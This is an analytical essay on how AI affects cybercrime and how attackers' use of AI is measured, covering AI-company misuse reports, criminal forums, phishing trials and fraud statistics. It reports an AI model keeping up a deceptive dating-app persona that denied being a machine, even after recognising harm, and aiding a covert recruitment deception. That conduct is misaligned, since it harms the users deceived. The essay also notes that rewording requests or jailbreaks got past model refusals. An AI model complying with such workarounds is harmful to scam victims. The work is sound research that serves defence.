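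The formula still works for a single target if the files have a monetary value. In the example, the spy would have to recover the whole $50,000 development cost from the ministry alone, so the exploit would be a better choice than a single phishing email only if the files were worth more than about $2.5 million to the spy. If AI cut the development cost to $5,000, the threshold would fall to about $250,000. A government might value some secrets far above either figure, and cheaper exploits wouldn't change how it chose to steal them. The government would gain more from AI that made an attack more likely to succeed.

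Florêncio and Herley say an attacker with a single target will choose the method with the highest probability of success for its cost, which they call that target's weakest link. This rule works well for an attacker with little money, but it can mislead when the target is very valuable. In the example, phishing gives a far higher probability of success per dollar, but if the files are worth $10 million, the exploit returns about $250,000 on average and one phishing email about $100,000.

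Spies still have good reason to try cheap methods first, because a ministry has many employees and one mistake may be enough. If a spy spends $4,000 sending phishing emails to 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling for it, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. Spies also have reason to look for rare mistakes that criminals ignore. An official who uses her dog's name as a password is fairly safe from criminals, since few other people do the same, but a spy who wants her files may well find out the dog's name.

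### Defenders adapt

Victims respond to attacks, so the success rates in the formula change. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this as a game played in rounds. The defender knows what it costs to block each of many possible attacks, but can only guess which are cheapest for the attacker. The attacker knows, and in each round uses the cheapest attack still open, provided it makes a profit. The defender sees the attack and can block it. If it is blocked, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

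Böhme and Moore found that an uncertain defender can do better by leaving some weaknesses open at first and seeing which ones attackers exploit. In one calculation with 25 possible attacks and moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to choose all defences at the start bought 12 and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later started with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but wasted less money and earned a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first defender.

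Card fraud in Britain followed a similar pattern. After banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, while fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had expected the fall in shops but did not foresee how quickly fraudsters would move elsewhere.

In the invented example, defenders could cancel out the effect of cheap exploits by patching faster. If the exploit worked on only 1% of targets, it would return $50 per target before development costs. Phishing, at a cost of $2 per target, returns $98, so it would still be the better choice even if AI wrote the exploit for free. Without faster patching, better training could push attackers toward exploits. If training halved the success rate of phishing to 0.5%, phishing would return $48 per target, and an exploit that cost $5,000 to develop would be the better choice for 25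 or more targets.

Letting attackers reveal the weak points may become riskier as AI improves. In Böhme and Moore's model, the cost of each attack stays the same from round to round, so what the defender learns about them stays true. A new AI model could make several kinds of attack cheaper at once, and last year's break-ins would then be a worse guide to next year's. The defender in the model can also fix each hole before the next attack, but a real company may not be able to if its attackers work faster than it can patch. When uncertainty was high, a defender who had to decide everything at the start bought no defences at all. One who could respond to attacks still started with seven defences and avoided attacks in about 84% of rounds. If AI makes attack costs harder to predict, companies will have more reason to spend on noticing attacks and fixing holes quickly.

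## How attackers' use of AI is observed and counted

Only the attacker sees all of an AI-assisted attack. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write an email in polished Japanese and repair a script, then uses both to steal files from a company in Osaka. The chatbot's maker has a record of two ordinary-looking requests but doesn't know what came of them. The victim's investigators find the email and the script but usually can't tell who or what wrote them. If the criminal asked for advice on a forum, researchers may find the question. If a survey later asks the victim whether the attackers used AI, the victim will have to guess.

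Published figures on attackers' use of AI disagree in large part because each comes from one of these vantage points.

### What victims and investigators can see

Incident responders reconstruct a break-in from logs, files and emails. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password leaves much the same record as a person who does. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) raises the question of whether a victim would notice that attackers had used AI. Mandiant's view that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 is therefore good evidence that AI had not produced unfamiliar kinds of attack, but weaker evidence about how many attackers had used AI to prepare.

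Investigators who recover a malicious program can sometimes tell that it uses AI, because a program that contacts a language model while it runs has to contain the means of doing so. Verizon notes that reports of malware that contains AI-assisted code or uses a language model grew sharply in late 2025 and early 2026. Some of that growth may be because more people are looking for such malware.

Style is a poorer clue, because attackers can change it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which people online had come to treat as a sign of AI writing. Ordinary programmers use AI too, so AI-written code in a malicious program may have come from a legitimate project.

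The best evidence of this kind comes from matching code found in attacks against an AI company's records. OpenAI found that some Chinese-language accounts had worked on code that shared details with malware described by the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint. It also examined a group of Korean-language accounts that resembled the people behind a known spying campaign, but found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware. Few investigators can make this comparison because it requires both the attack code and the AI company's records.

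Surveys and complaints depend on what victims believe. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonations and AI-enabled malware. The survey covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Employees may well realise afterwards that an executive on a call was fake, but they cannot tell whether a model wrote a well-written email they opened, so surveys probably overstate deepfakes relative to AI-written text.

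The FBI's complaint data have a similar problem. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and puts total losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2024 at $16.6 billion. Reported losses from AI fraud in 2025 would be about 5% of that total. The true share could be much higher if most victims never suspect AI, or lower if some blame AI for an ordinary scam.

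### The withdrawn 80% claim

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (April 2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware incidents they had collected from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to attackers who used AI. Two of the four researchers were at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

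They reached this figure by labelling groups of attackers, not individual attacks. Their list has eight "AI-enabled" ransomware groups, from LockBit with 815 incidents to FunkSec with 74. The groups' incidents add up to exactly 2,272, so they counted every attack by a listed group, whether or not it used AI. If one LockBit member had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would have counted all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-enabled.

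The evidence for the labels was also thin. For Akira, which had 314 incidents, the paper cites an article whose title calls the group "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but most of the attacks in the count happened before 2025. For LockBit and three others, it cites a general CISA overview of each group. FunkSec is the only one of the eight groups with a reference whose title describes its ransomware as AI-powered, and its attacks make up 2.6% of the total. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, though neither used AI.

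TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the paper had no evidence that the groups used AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Siegel replied that its main points were that ransomware attackers are using AI more, that companies can prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it".

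### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues made a far more careful count from inside Anthropic. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and company investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned for cyber misuse that year because they lacked enough detail to show which techniques the person was using.

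For each account, the researchers wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described, and matched them to entries in ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation seems to be one technique in one account. If so, someone who had Claude write one phishing email counts the same as someone who had it write 10,000.

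| What the account's owner sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Switching off or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of the work was preparation. Lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others on the same network, appeared in only 54 accounts. Some methods that are routine in real attacks on companies, such as abusing cloud services and the systems that manage Windows logins, were also rare. Attackers may not have wanted help inside a victim's network, or may not have thought AI would be any good at it.

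The way Anthropic gathered the accounts could produce part of the same pattern. If it closes an account while the owner is still writing malware, they can't go on to ask Claude about lateral movement. Few attempted break-ins get as far as lateral movement anyway, with or without AI. An attacker inside a network may also prefer a tool that doesn't send data to an American company.

Selection probably distorts the sample in two opposite directions. Attackers who split a task into harmless-looking pieces are less likely to be noticed, so the sample should contain too many careless people. But accounts also had to contain enough detail to be included, which favours those with long records, and these tend to belong to heavy users. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed, so the 6.5% is a share of the accounts studied, not of all attackers who use AI, or even of all who use Claude.

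### The risk score and its rise

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for who the attacker appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their parts instead, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attacker without a target can't do damage.

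Anthropic added the parts of its score instead of multiplying them because it wanted to know which accounts deserved attention. Suppose each of the three parts gets up to ten points, and someone with clear criminal intent has used the model to build working malware but has no known victim. The parts might be eight, eight and zero. Adding them gives 16 out of 30, but multiplying gives zero, so the account would be missed. Multiplying would also miss an inexperienced user who makes a dangerous self-spreading program without meaning any harm. The researchers acknowledge that a drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

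The share of accounts at medium risk or above, the figure that drew the most notice, rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If each half had about 400 accounts, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about seven percentage points, so the rise reflects a real change.

Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also think attackers' behavior itself changed, because more of them, including people of low and moderate skill, were asking for help with live operations. From the first half of the period to the second, requests about finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and those about automated data theft by 6.2%. Requests about developing capabilities fell by 12% and those about phishing by 8.6%.

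These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk. An 8.6% fall in occurrences would reduce 100 phishing observations to about 91. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, the most common techniques hardly changed, and in both halves attackers used Claude mostly for the early stages. If people were asking for much the same things, most of the rise must have come from other parts of the score, such as a more dangerous-looking attacker, a larger contribution from the model or a more serious victim.

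A cut-off can also make a moderate change look dramatic. The average score over the year was 46.8, and the cut-off between low and medium risk was evidently near the middle of the scores, where accounts are most concentrated. About a third of accounts were above it in one six-month period, and more than half were in the next. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average had to move by only about 0.6 standard deviations to produce the whole change. If the standard deviation were ten points, that would be six points out of 100.

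Newer models may have raised the scores without attackers becoming more ambitious. Anthropic released more capable versions of Claude during the year, and a model that does more of the work contributes more to the harm. The increase in danger would still be real. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same kinds of request in both halves with the same detection methods, and the published figures don't allow that.

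Lateral movement was the clearest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that involved it had an average risk score of 56.4. This finding is partly circular, because the score includes impact, and someone moving through a victim's network has usually done some harm already. The person's technical skill and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk, each at a little under 0.3. Whether the person used a chat window, a direct connection to the model or the coding agent Claude Code made no measurable difference.

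A count of techniques also doesn't show how attackers combine them. The highest score, 100, went to a state-linked espionage group that used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many of the steps in sequence by itself, and ATT&CK had no label for that.

### Mostly familiar techniques

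Anthropic gave Verizon an earlier version of the same data, with 793 accounts. Verizon found a median of about 15 techniques per account, with 40 or 50 in extreme cases. It reported that fewer than 1% of the accounts were at high or critical risk. That figure is not directly comparable with the 56% at medium or above a few months later, because the two cover different categories and come from different scoring methods. The rating in Verizon's report drew on the number of alerts, the person's technical skill and the product they used. Guru and colleagues later found that skill and product are weak indicators of risk.

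Verizon checked whether the attackers in Anthropic's data were using AI for unusual methods. MITRE lists known malicious programs and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon's analysts counted how many listed programs already used each technique in the data. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none, such as hiding code in the firmware that starts a computer. Most of the AI-assisted work therefore used techniques that had plenty of existing examples to copy.

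Verizon points out that the measure could not identify an entirely new method as new, because every request had to fit an ATT&CK technique. The result is also more informative about defenders than about attackers. Security teams already know how to detect a technique with 55 known examples, but a particular criminal may never have been able to carry it out. A person who gets a working password stealer from Claude has gained a lot, even if thieves have been writing them for 20 years.

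Verizon then looked only at the 837 observations of techniques for getting in. Phishing made up 44% of these and exploiting software flaws 32%. Attackers who ask Claude for help getting in therefore ask most often about phishing, although breaches most often start with software flaws.

### OpenAI's scams and influence campaigns

OpenAI publishes selected cases instead of a count. Its October 2025 report has three cyber cases, in which Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking users sought help with malware or phishing. It also covers scam centres probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, and covert propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers two scams, four influence operations and one group that gathered information on US officials and wrote them deceptive emails. Its June report,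 *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns and no cyber cases.

This is not evidence of a decline in hacking with ChatGPT, because OpenAI chooses cases to illustrate a point. The June report covers a single theme, in which the company has a stake. One of the two campaigns it describes opposed the building of data centres, and accounts connected to the other spread false claims about OpenAI.

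The scammers in these reports mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and handle office administration. One centre, probably in Myanmar, used it to arrange schedules and assign dormitory places. In the October report, OpenAI concluded that the people it had banned were mostly adding AI to existing routines rather than designing new ones around it. It found no new offensive capabilities in the three cyber cases. Its models had refused openly malicious requests, so users asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere.

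Much of the contrast with Anthropic comes from how each company chose its material. Anthropic's study includes only accounts that broke its cyber rules, so romance scams were unlikely to be included, however common they were on Claude. OpenAI's reports cover every kind of abuse. The difference therefore gives almost no evidence about whether fraudsters prefer ChatGPT.

A company's products probably also affect what kinds of misuse it sees. Of the 832 accounts, 80% used Claude Code, which people mainly use to write and run software, so it isn't surprising that 69% of them were developing capabilities. ChatGPT has a much broader range of users, and a scam worker who needs a message translated has little reason to use a coding agent.

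Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sees what attackers do with its rivals' models. The Chinese-language phishing group in OpenAI's October report also looked into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI found that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to people OpenAI had banned a year earlier. Adding the two companies' cases together would count such people twice. One company's records alone would show only some of the tasks they use AI for.

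The two companies still agree that most attackers apply AI to methods they already know. Their agreement deserves some weight because their products, users and ways of choosing cases differ so much. But both have a reason to favour this finding, since saying that a model gave criminals nothing new defends the product. They also have a reason to describe alarming misuse, because doing so advertises how capable their products are.

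### Criminal forums

Underground forums let researchers study attackers' use of AI without relying on AI companies. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They found little sign that AI was letting unskilled people into cybercrime. Skilled users had replaced copied code, error checking and reference sheets with chatbots, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already download scripts that worked.

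The main changes were in areas that already relied on automation, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. Most people used mainstream AI products instead of the "dark" chatbots that criminals advertise to each other. Many of those chatbots add little to the systems they run on. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 such services ran on just eight underlying systems.

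This can be true even though Anthropic found people of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations. Anthropic's data include anyone who tried, and it is hard to tell from them whether a beginner's attack worked. Forum members, by contrast, discuss what they think is worth using and complain about what didn't work. But Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out organised crime groups and states, which are the most likely to build elaborate systems and the least likely to discuss them in a forum.

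Sundriyal and colleagues studied the stage of fraud at which criminals start using AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. They sorted the communities into six stages, from hacking tools and stolen card data, through methods and forged identity papers, to attacks on banks and money laundering. Talk of generative AI was widespread in the communities where people learn and trade know-how, but nearly absent in those where they discuss carrying out fraud and extracting the money.

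That fits Herley's argument that turning stolen logins into cash is the slow step, since a chatbot is little help in recruiting someone to receive a transfer. Alternatively, money launderers may use AI without posting about it. The laundering and banking communities had about 1,500 posts each, while the general fraud community had more than 31,000, and the study left out the criminal marketplaces' discussion boards. People often post to learn or to build a reputation, and may have no reason to post once they are making money.

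Forums also give some evidence about models that no company monitors. Some people alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three forums for the names of these "uncensored" models, using a list of 1,124 keywords, and collected 16,106 listings. Only 32 remained after filtering and manual checks, and these mentioned a total of 61 models. About 20 of the 32 promoted finished products such as WormGPT, and the rest included instructions for building one's own.

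The search found just 32 listings, but it could detect only people who named the model they used. Neither forum researchers nor AI companies can see when someone runs an uncensored model on a home computer and never mentions it. This gap in the evidence will matter more as more capable open-weight models appear.

### From use to uplift

Anthropic's risk score comes closest of these figures to measuring uplift, because one of its three parts is the model's contribution. But the researchers judge that contribution from the account's activity, without knowing what the same person would have done with a search engine, a bought tool or a rival model.

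One way to estimate attackers' use of AI is to compare abuse before and after a tool's release. Hughes and colleagues mention research that found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and of abusive internet addresses both increased after ChatGPT came out. But scams also grow when cryptocurrency prices rise or more scam centres open, so the increase can't be attributed to ChatGPT without a comparison group that had no access to it.

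Verizon's comparison of attackers' AI requests with breaches is more informative. Attackers often ask AI for help with phishing, so if AI made phishing much more effective, phishing should account for a growing share of breaches. According to Verizon, its share stayed at 16%. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI improves weaker writers' English without making their emails work more often.

That conclusion has limits. The number of break-ins by one method can grow while its share stays the same, if break-ins by other methods grow equally fast. Verizon's breach data also exclude fraud against individuals, where better messages may have had more effect. And an attacker who produces the same emails with a tenth of the labour benefits even if no more people fall for them. A breach count might reflect a higher success rate, but it can't show that an attack takes less labour.

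Some of OpenAI's cases happen to offer evidence of how much AI mattered. In one influence operation, some posts from an AI-generated batch were seen tens of thousands of times and others from the same batch by almost nobody. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggest that the campaign went ahead without OpenAI's model. If so, the operation didn't need ChatGPT, though it might have run better with it.

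OpenAI has little evidence of how successful scams are. One Cambodian romance scam seemed to deal with hundreds of targets at a time and take in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. Even if they are right, a scam centre with many workers and paid advertising might have earned about as much without a chatbot.

A better estimate would follow the same criminal groups over time. Ransomware gangs are easier to follow than most because many publish the names of victims who don't pay. Researchers who knew when a gang had started to use AI could compare its monthly victim count and its time from entry to encryption with those of similar gangs that had not. They would have to allow for the possibility that gangs already growing are the first to try new tools. But information about which gangs have adopted AI, and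 when, is currently split between AI companies, investigators and the criminals themselves.

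## Phishing, cloned voices and other deception of people

Researchers can study deception more directly than most attacks, because they can send fake phishing emails to volunteers or staff and count who clicks. These trials have comparison groups, which real attacks lack. But they measure only the early part of a fraud, and AI has changed some stages of fraud much more than others.

### A campaign from research to payment

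A criminal who wants the accounts department of a German machinery maker to pay a false invoice first has to find out who approves payments and which suppliers they deal with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) researched four people by hand to time the work, and spent more than 23 minutes on each. Their AI tool did the same job by searching the web. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people in their trial, and described the wrong person for 4%.

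The researchers needed another ten minutes to write each email by hand, while the tool did both the research and the writing for about four cents a person. An AI model can also write fluent German for a criminal who doesn't know the language. A phishing email may differ from an honest one only in the sender's intent. Most models refused to write an email that the researchers called phishing, but rewording the request got around this.

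AI helps less with delivering the email, which has to get past the spam filter and come from an address the recipient trusts. Heiding and colleagues had to tone down the ordinary spam they used for comparison because email programs kept blocking it. Recipients who grew suspicious of any of the study's emails most often gave the sender as the reason. AI does help attackers build the websites that the messages link to. Jia, of the security company ReliaQuest, reports that attackers used it to create thousands of fake pages for booking platforms and businesses in one campaign, and 30 to 40 similar phishing domains at once in another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated much of this work.

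The clerk may reply with a question or ask for a call. To respond, the criminal used to need someone who spoke the clerk's language and was free at the right hour. AI can now answer emails at any time and imitate a voice.

Language models are little help in moving stolen money through mules, and criminals who want to steal logins can rent most of what they need. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month. At its peak it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. It copied victims' passwords and login sessions as they signed in, so one-time codes from a phone gave no protection. Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's domains in 2026, and Microsoft says this contributed to lasting declines in several phishing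 techniques. Criminals could still use AI to write their emails, so the declines suggest that many of them had depended more on the service than on the quality of their writing.

### Trials of phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and offered each a $5 gift card. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that anyone would count clicks.

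The researchers randomly split the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group received the toned-down spam, and 12% clicked on its link. Another received an email by human experts that invited students from any field to join research projects, and 54% clicked. For the third group, the AI tool researched each person and wrote an individual email without help, and 54% clicked. In the last group, a person checked the AI's work and sometimes corrected it, and 56% clicked.

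With groups this small, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The gap between 12% and 54% is still too wide to attribute to chance. But it doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than people, because the human experts also reached 54%, using a single email for the whole group. The AI therefore got no more clicks with its research on each recipient than the experts got with one message on a well-chosen subject.

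Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They found public information online about just over half of the staff, then used language models running on their own computers to turn it into profiles and then into individual emails. Criminals could do the same to avoid an AI company's monitoring. A senior researcher who specialises in phishing also wrote individual emails to 100 of the staff, spending seven minutes on each.

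| Type of email | Staff targeted | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate from about 6% to 10% among people with information online, which is less than double. The study concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this exaggerates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to staff with information online and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. The 6% figure is the average for 600 people who had information online and received generic emails, in groups with click rates from 3.3% to 7.6%.

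More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Staff with the most information online clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for those with less. The models reused less of the longer profiles in their emails, which may have made the messages vaguer. Well-known academics may also be more careful, or receive so many invitations that they ignore most of them.

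In the German trial, the human specialist did more than twice as well as the AI, whereas the two were level in Heiding and colleagues' trial. The German trial used individual human emails and smaller AI models. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on what AI can do. They warned staff about the phishing exercise a week beforehand, which probably reduced clicks. They also set the university's spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker could not do.

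The AI emails cost about three cents each. A specialist would need about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people. If the 24.2% rate held, the specialist would get about 800 clicks, compared with the AI's 330. At $50 an hour, each extra click would cost about $41. An attacker with a short list of valuable targets should be willing to pay that. A gang with thousands of possible victims and few skilled writers would do better with the AI.

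For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether they do so more often than a criminal's own. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and the researchers think this made them more careful.

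Heiding and Lermen also tested four simple ways to get six models to write scams aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time under at least one method. A scammer needs only one model that complies, so one company's strict refusals do little to reduce the supply of scam emails.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested which personal details make a message convincing. In the study, 180 US workers judged emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs at four levels of detail, from naming only the workplace to including a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, roughly doubling them from lowest to highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so an AI that researches the wrong person may do worse than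 one that does no research. However, the workers knew the emails were fake, and what people say they would do is a weak guide to how they handle real email.

All of these trials end when the recipient clicks a link, or earlier. A click usually does no harm until the victim types in a password, runs a program or sends money. If personalised emails attract curious people who then stop at the login page, the click rates overstate the gain to attackers. The models tested were also at least a year old by late 2026, and a newer one might match the human specialist.

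### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

Microsoft writes in its 2026 article that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Readers would naturally take this as a measurement from real attacks. A summary of Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report also gives 54% as the rate for "AI-automated phishing emails". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated both percentages from the report, along with a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

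Microsoft's figures almost certainly come from Heiding and colleagues' trial of 101 people in late 2024. Their paper has the same 54%, 12% and 50-fold estimate, and they called the group that reached 54% "AI-automated". The 50-fold estimate comes from the researchers' economic calculations for large audiences, and nobody observed it in a real scam.

The trial showed that in 2024 an AI tool could research a small group of students and academics and write them emails that did as well as one by human experts, for about four cents each. It can't show that real AI-assisted campaigns get 54% of recipients to click, or that a criminal who starts using AI will get 4.5 times as many clicks. That ratio compares the AI emails with a poorly targeted message that got 12%, and the human experts' email showed that a better subject could achieve the same gain without AI.

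Microsoft's article makes the figure look even larger by calling the change a "450% increase". A rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase, as Heiding and colleagues say. The figures may also seem new for some time, because a journal published the trial again in June 2026, with the same results, as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026).

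### Long conversations and cloned faces

Many frauds depend on weeks of conversation, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which AI wrote the messages. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play invented people on them. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users. Users paid for extra messages and matches. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and instructed Claude never to admit that it was a machine.

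A worker who typed a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day would send about 20,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed more than 100 such workers to send as many messages as Claude did. The studio still hired gig workers, and about a quarter of the profiles belonged to them. They made the live video calls and followed users on social media to convince doubtful users that the app was genuine.

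Claude was unlikely to notice the fraud from any single chat, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and contained nothing about payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users mentioned serious illness or distress and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, but it stayed in its role.

In another case in the report, a China-based operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to plan a covert recruitment campaign aimed at Uyghurs in Syria. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and judged how convincing the deception was. It refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. Before such tools existed, the operator would have needed an interpreter willing to take part.

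Cloned voices help attackers most when the victim knows the person being imitated, such as a boss or grandchild. They help much less when the caller poses to a help desk as an employee who needs a password reset, as in some of Mandiant's cases. The help desk may never have heard the real employee speak, so any confident caller could be convincing without a clone.

In the best-known case, in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's finance chief and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but transferred about $25 million after a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues. The people on the call were deepfakes, which Hong Kong police believed the criminals had made in advance from existing footage.

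The FBI puts losses from business email compromise, which includes posing as an executive to get staff to make payments, at $3 billion in 2025. Arup's employee doubted the written message, so better writing may not have been enough to get the money. The video made the message seem genuine. Many people would have trusted an order after seeing and hearing the person who gave it, and in this case AI removed that check. A single case can't show how often this works, since companies seldom announce the fake calls that their staff saw through.

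### The FBI's count of losses

According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI says scammers use AI to make fake profiles and identity documents, clone voices, and produce videos of public figures or the victim's relatives. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of all complaints in 2025. They accounted for $893 million in reported losses, or 4.3% of that year's $20.877 billion total, as given by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

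The average loss in an AI-related complaint was roughly twice the average for all complaints, but this doesn't mean that AI doubled what a scam earns. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, in which victims tend to lose a lot with or without AI. AI-related cases made up about 7% of investment fraud losses and about 2% of other losses.

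Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses linked to it, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The FBI warns that the AI figure may be too low, though some complaints may mention AI only because the scammers were selling a fake AI product, such as a trading program. This was the FBI's first separate count, so it can't yet show a trend.

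### What incident responders see

Jia concludes that AI has made familiar methods cheaper, faster and harder to spot, but has not created new ones. Besides the fake websites, ReliaQuest found North Korean workers using AI in schemes to get remote IT jobs under false identities. These workers need believable personas, which AI makes quick to create and easy to discard.

In many cases, however, attackers exploit the popularity of AI rather than the technology itself. *How AI is reshaping the threat landscape* (Scholes, 2026) describes incidents that the security company Expel handled in the first three months of 2026. In February, nearly half of Expel's malware incidents involved browser extensions that posed as AI tools and stole the user's conversations with chatbots. In March, the leading malware threat came from web pages that copied the installation instructions for Claude Code and replaced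 the commands with harmful ones. Expel found 46 such pages in a month.

ClickFix and its variants, which persuade people to run a harmful command themselves, accounted for 43.7% of malware delivery in Expel's data for the quarter. Attackers don't need AI to make a fake installation page, because they can copy the real one. Scholes argues that AI has greatly reduced the cost of running large deception campaigns, but incident counts don't measure what attackers spent. Expel's figures are better evidence that people are eager to install AI tools than that AI has made these campaigns cheaper. Any tally of "AI-related attacks" that includes these cases will overstate how much AI helps attackers.

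### Whether better lures add much

Sceptics object that phishing already worked, so better text can't add much. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, who sent 7,225 students simulated phishing emails devised and written by people, years before ChatGPT existed. The email that threatened their course registration got clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions.

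The newer trials mostly support this objection on the writing itself. Generic AI emails did no better than generic human ones at the German university. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two in an organisation of about 9,000 employees and, according to Czybik and colleagues, found that the AI emails matched the human ones. Choosing a subject the victim cares about seems to matter much more than writing fluently, and competent criminals could already choose such subjects. This would also help explain why phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data has stayed flat.

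The usual reply is that criminals were limited mainly by a lack of time to tailor messages, language skills to reach more countries, and staff to keep conversations going, rather than by the quality of their text.

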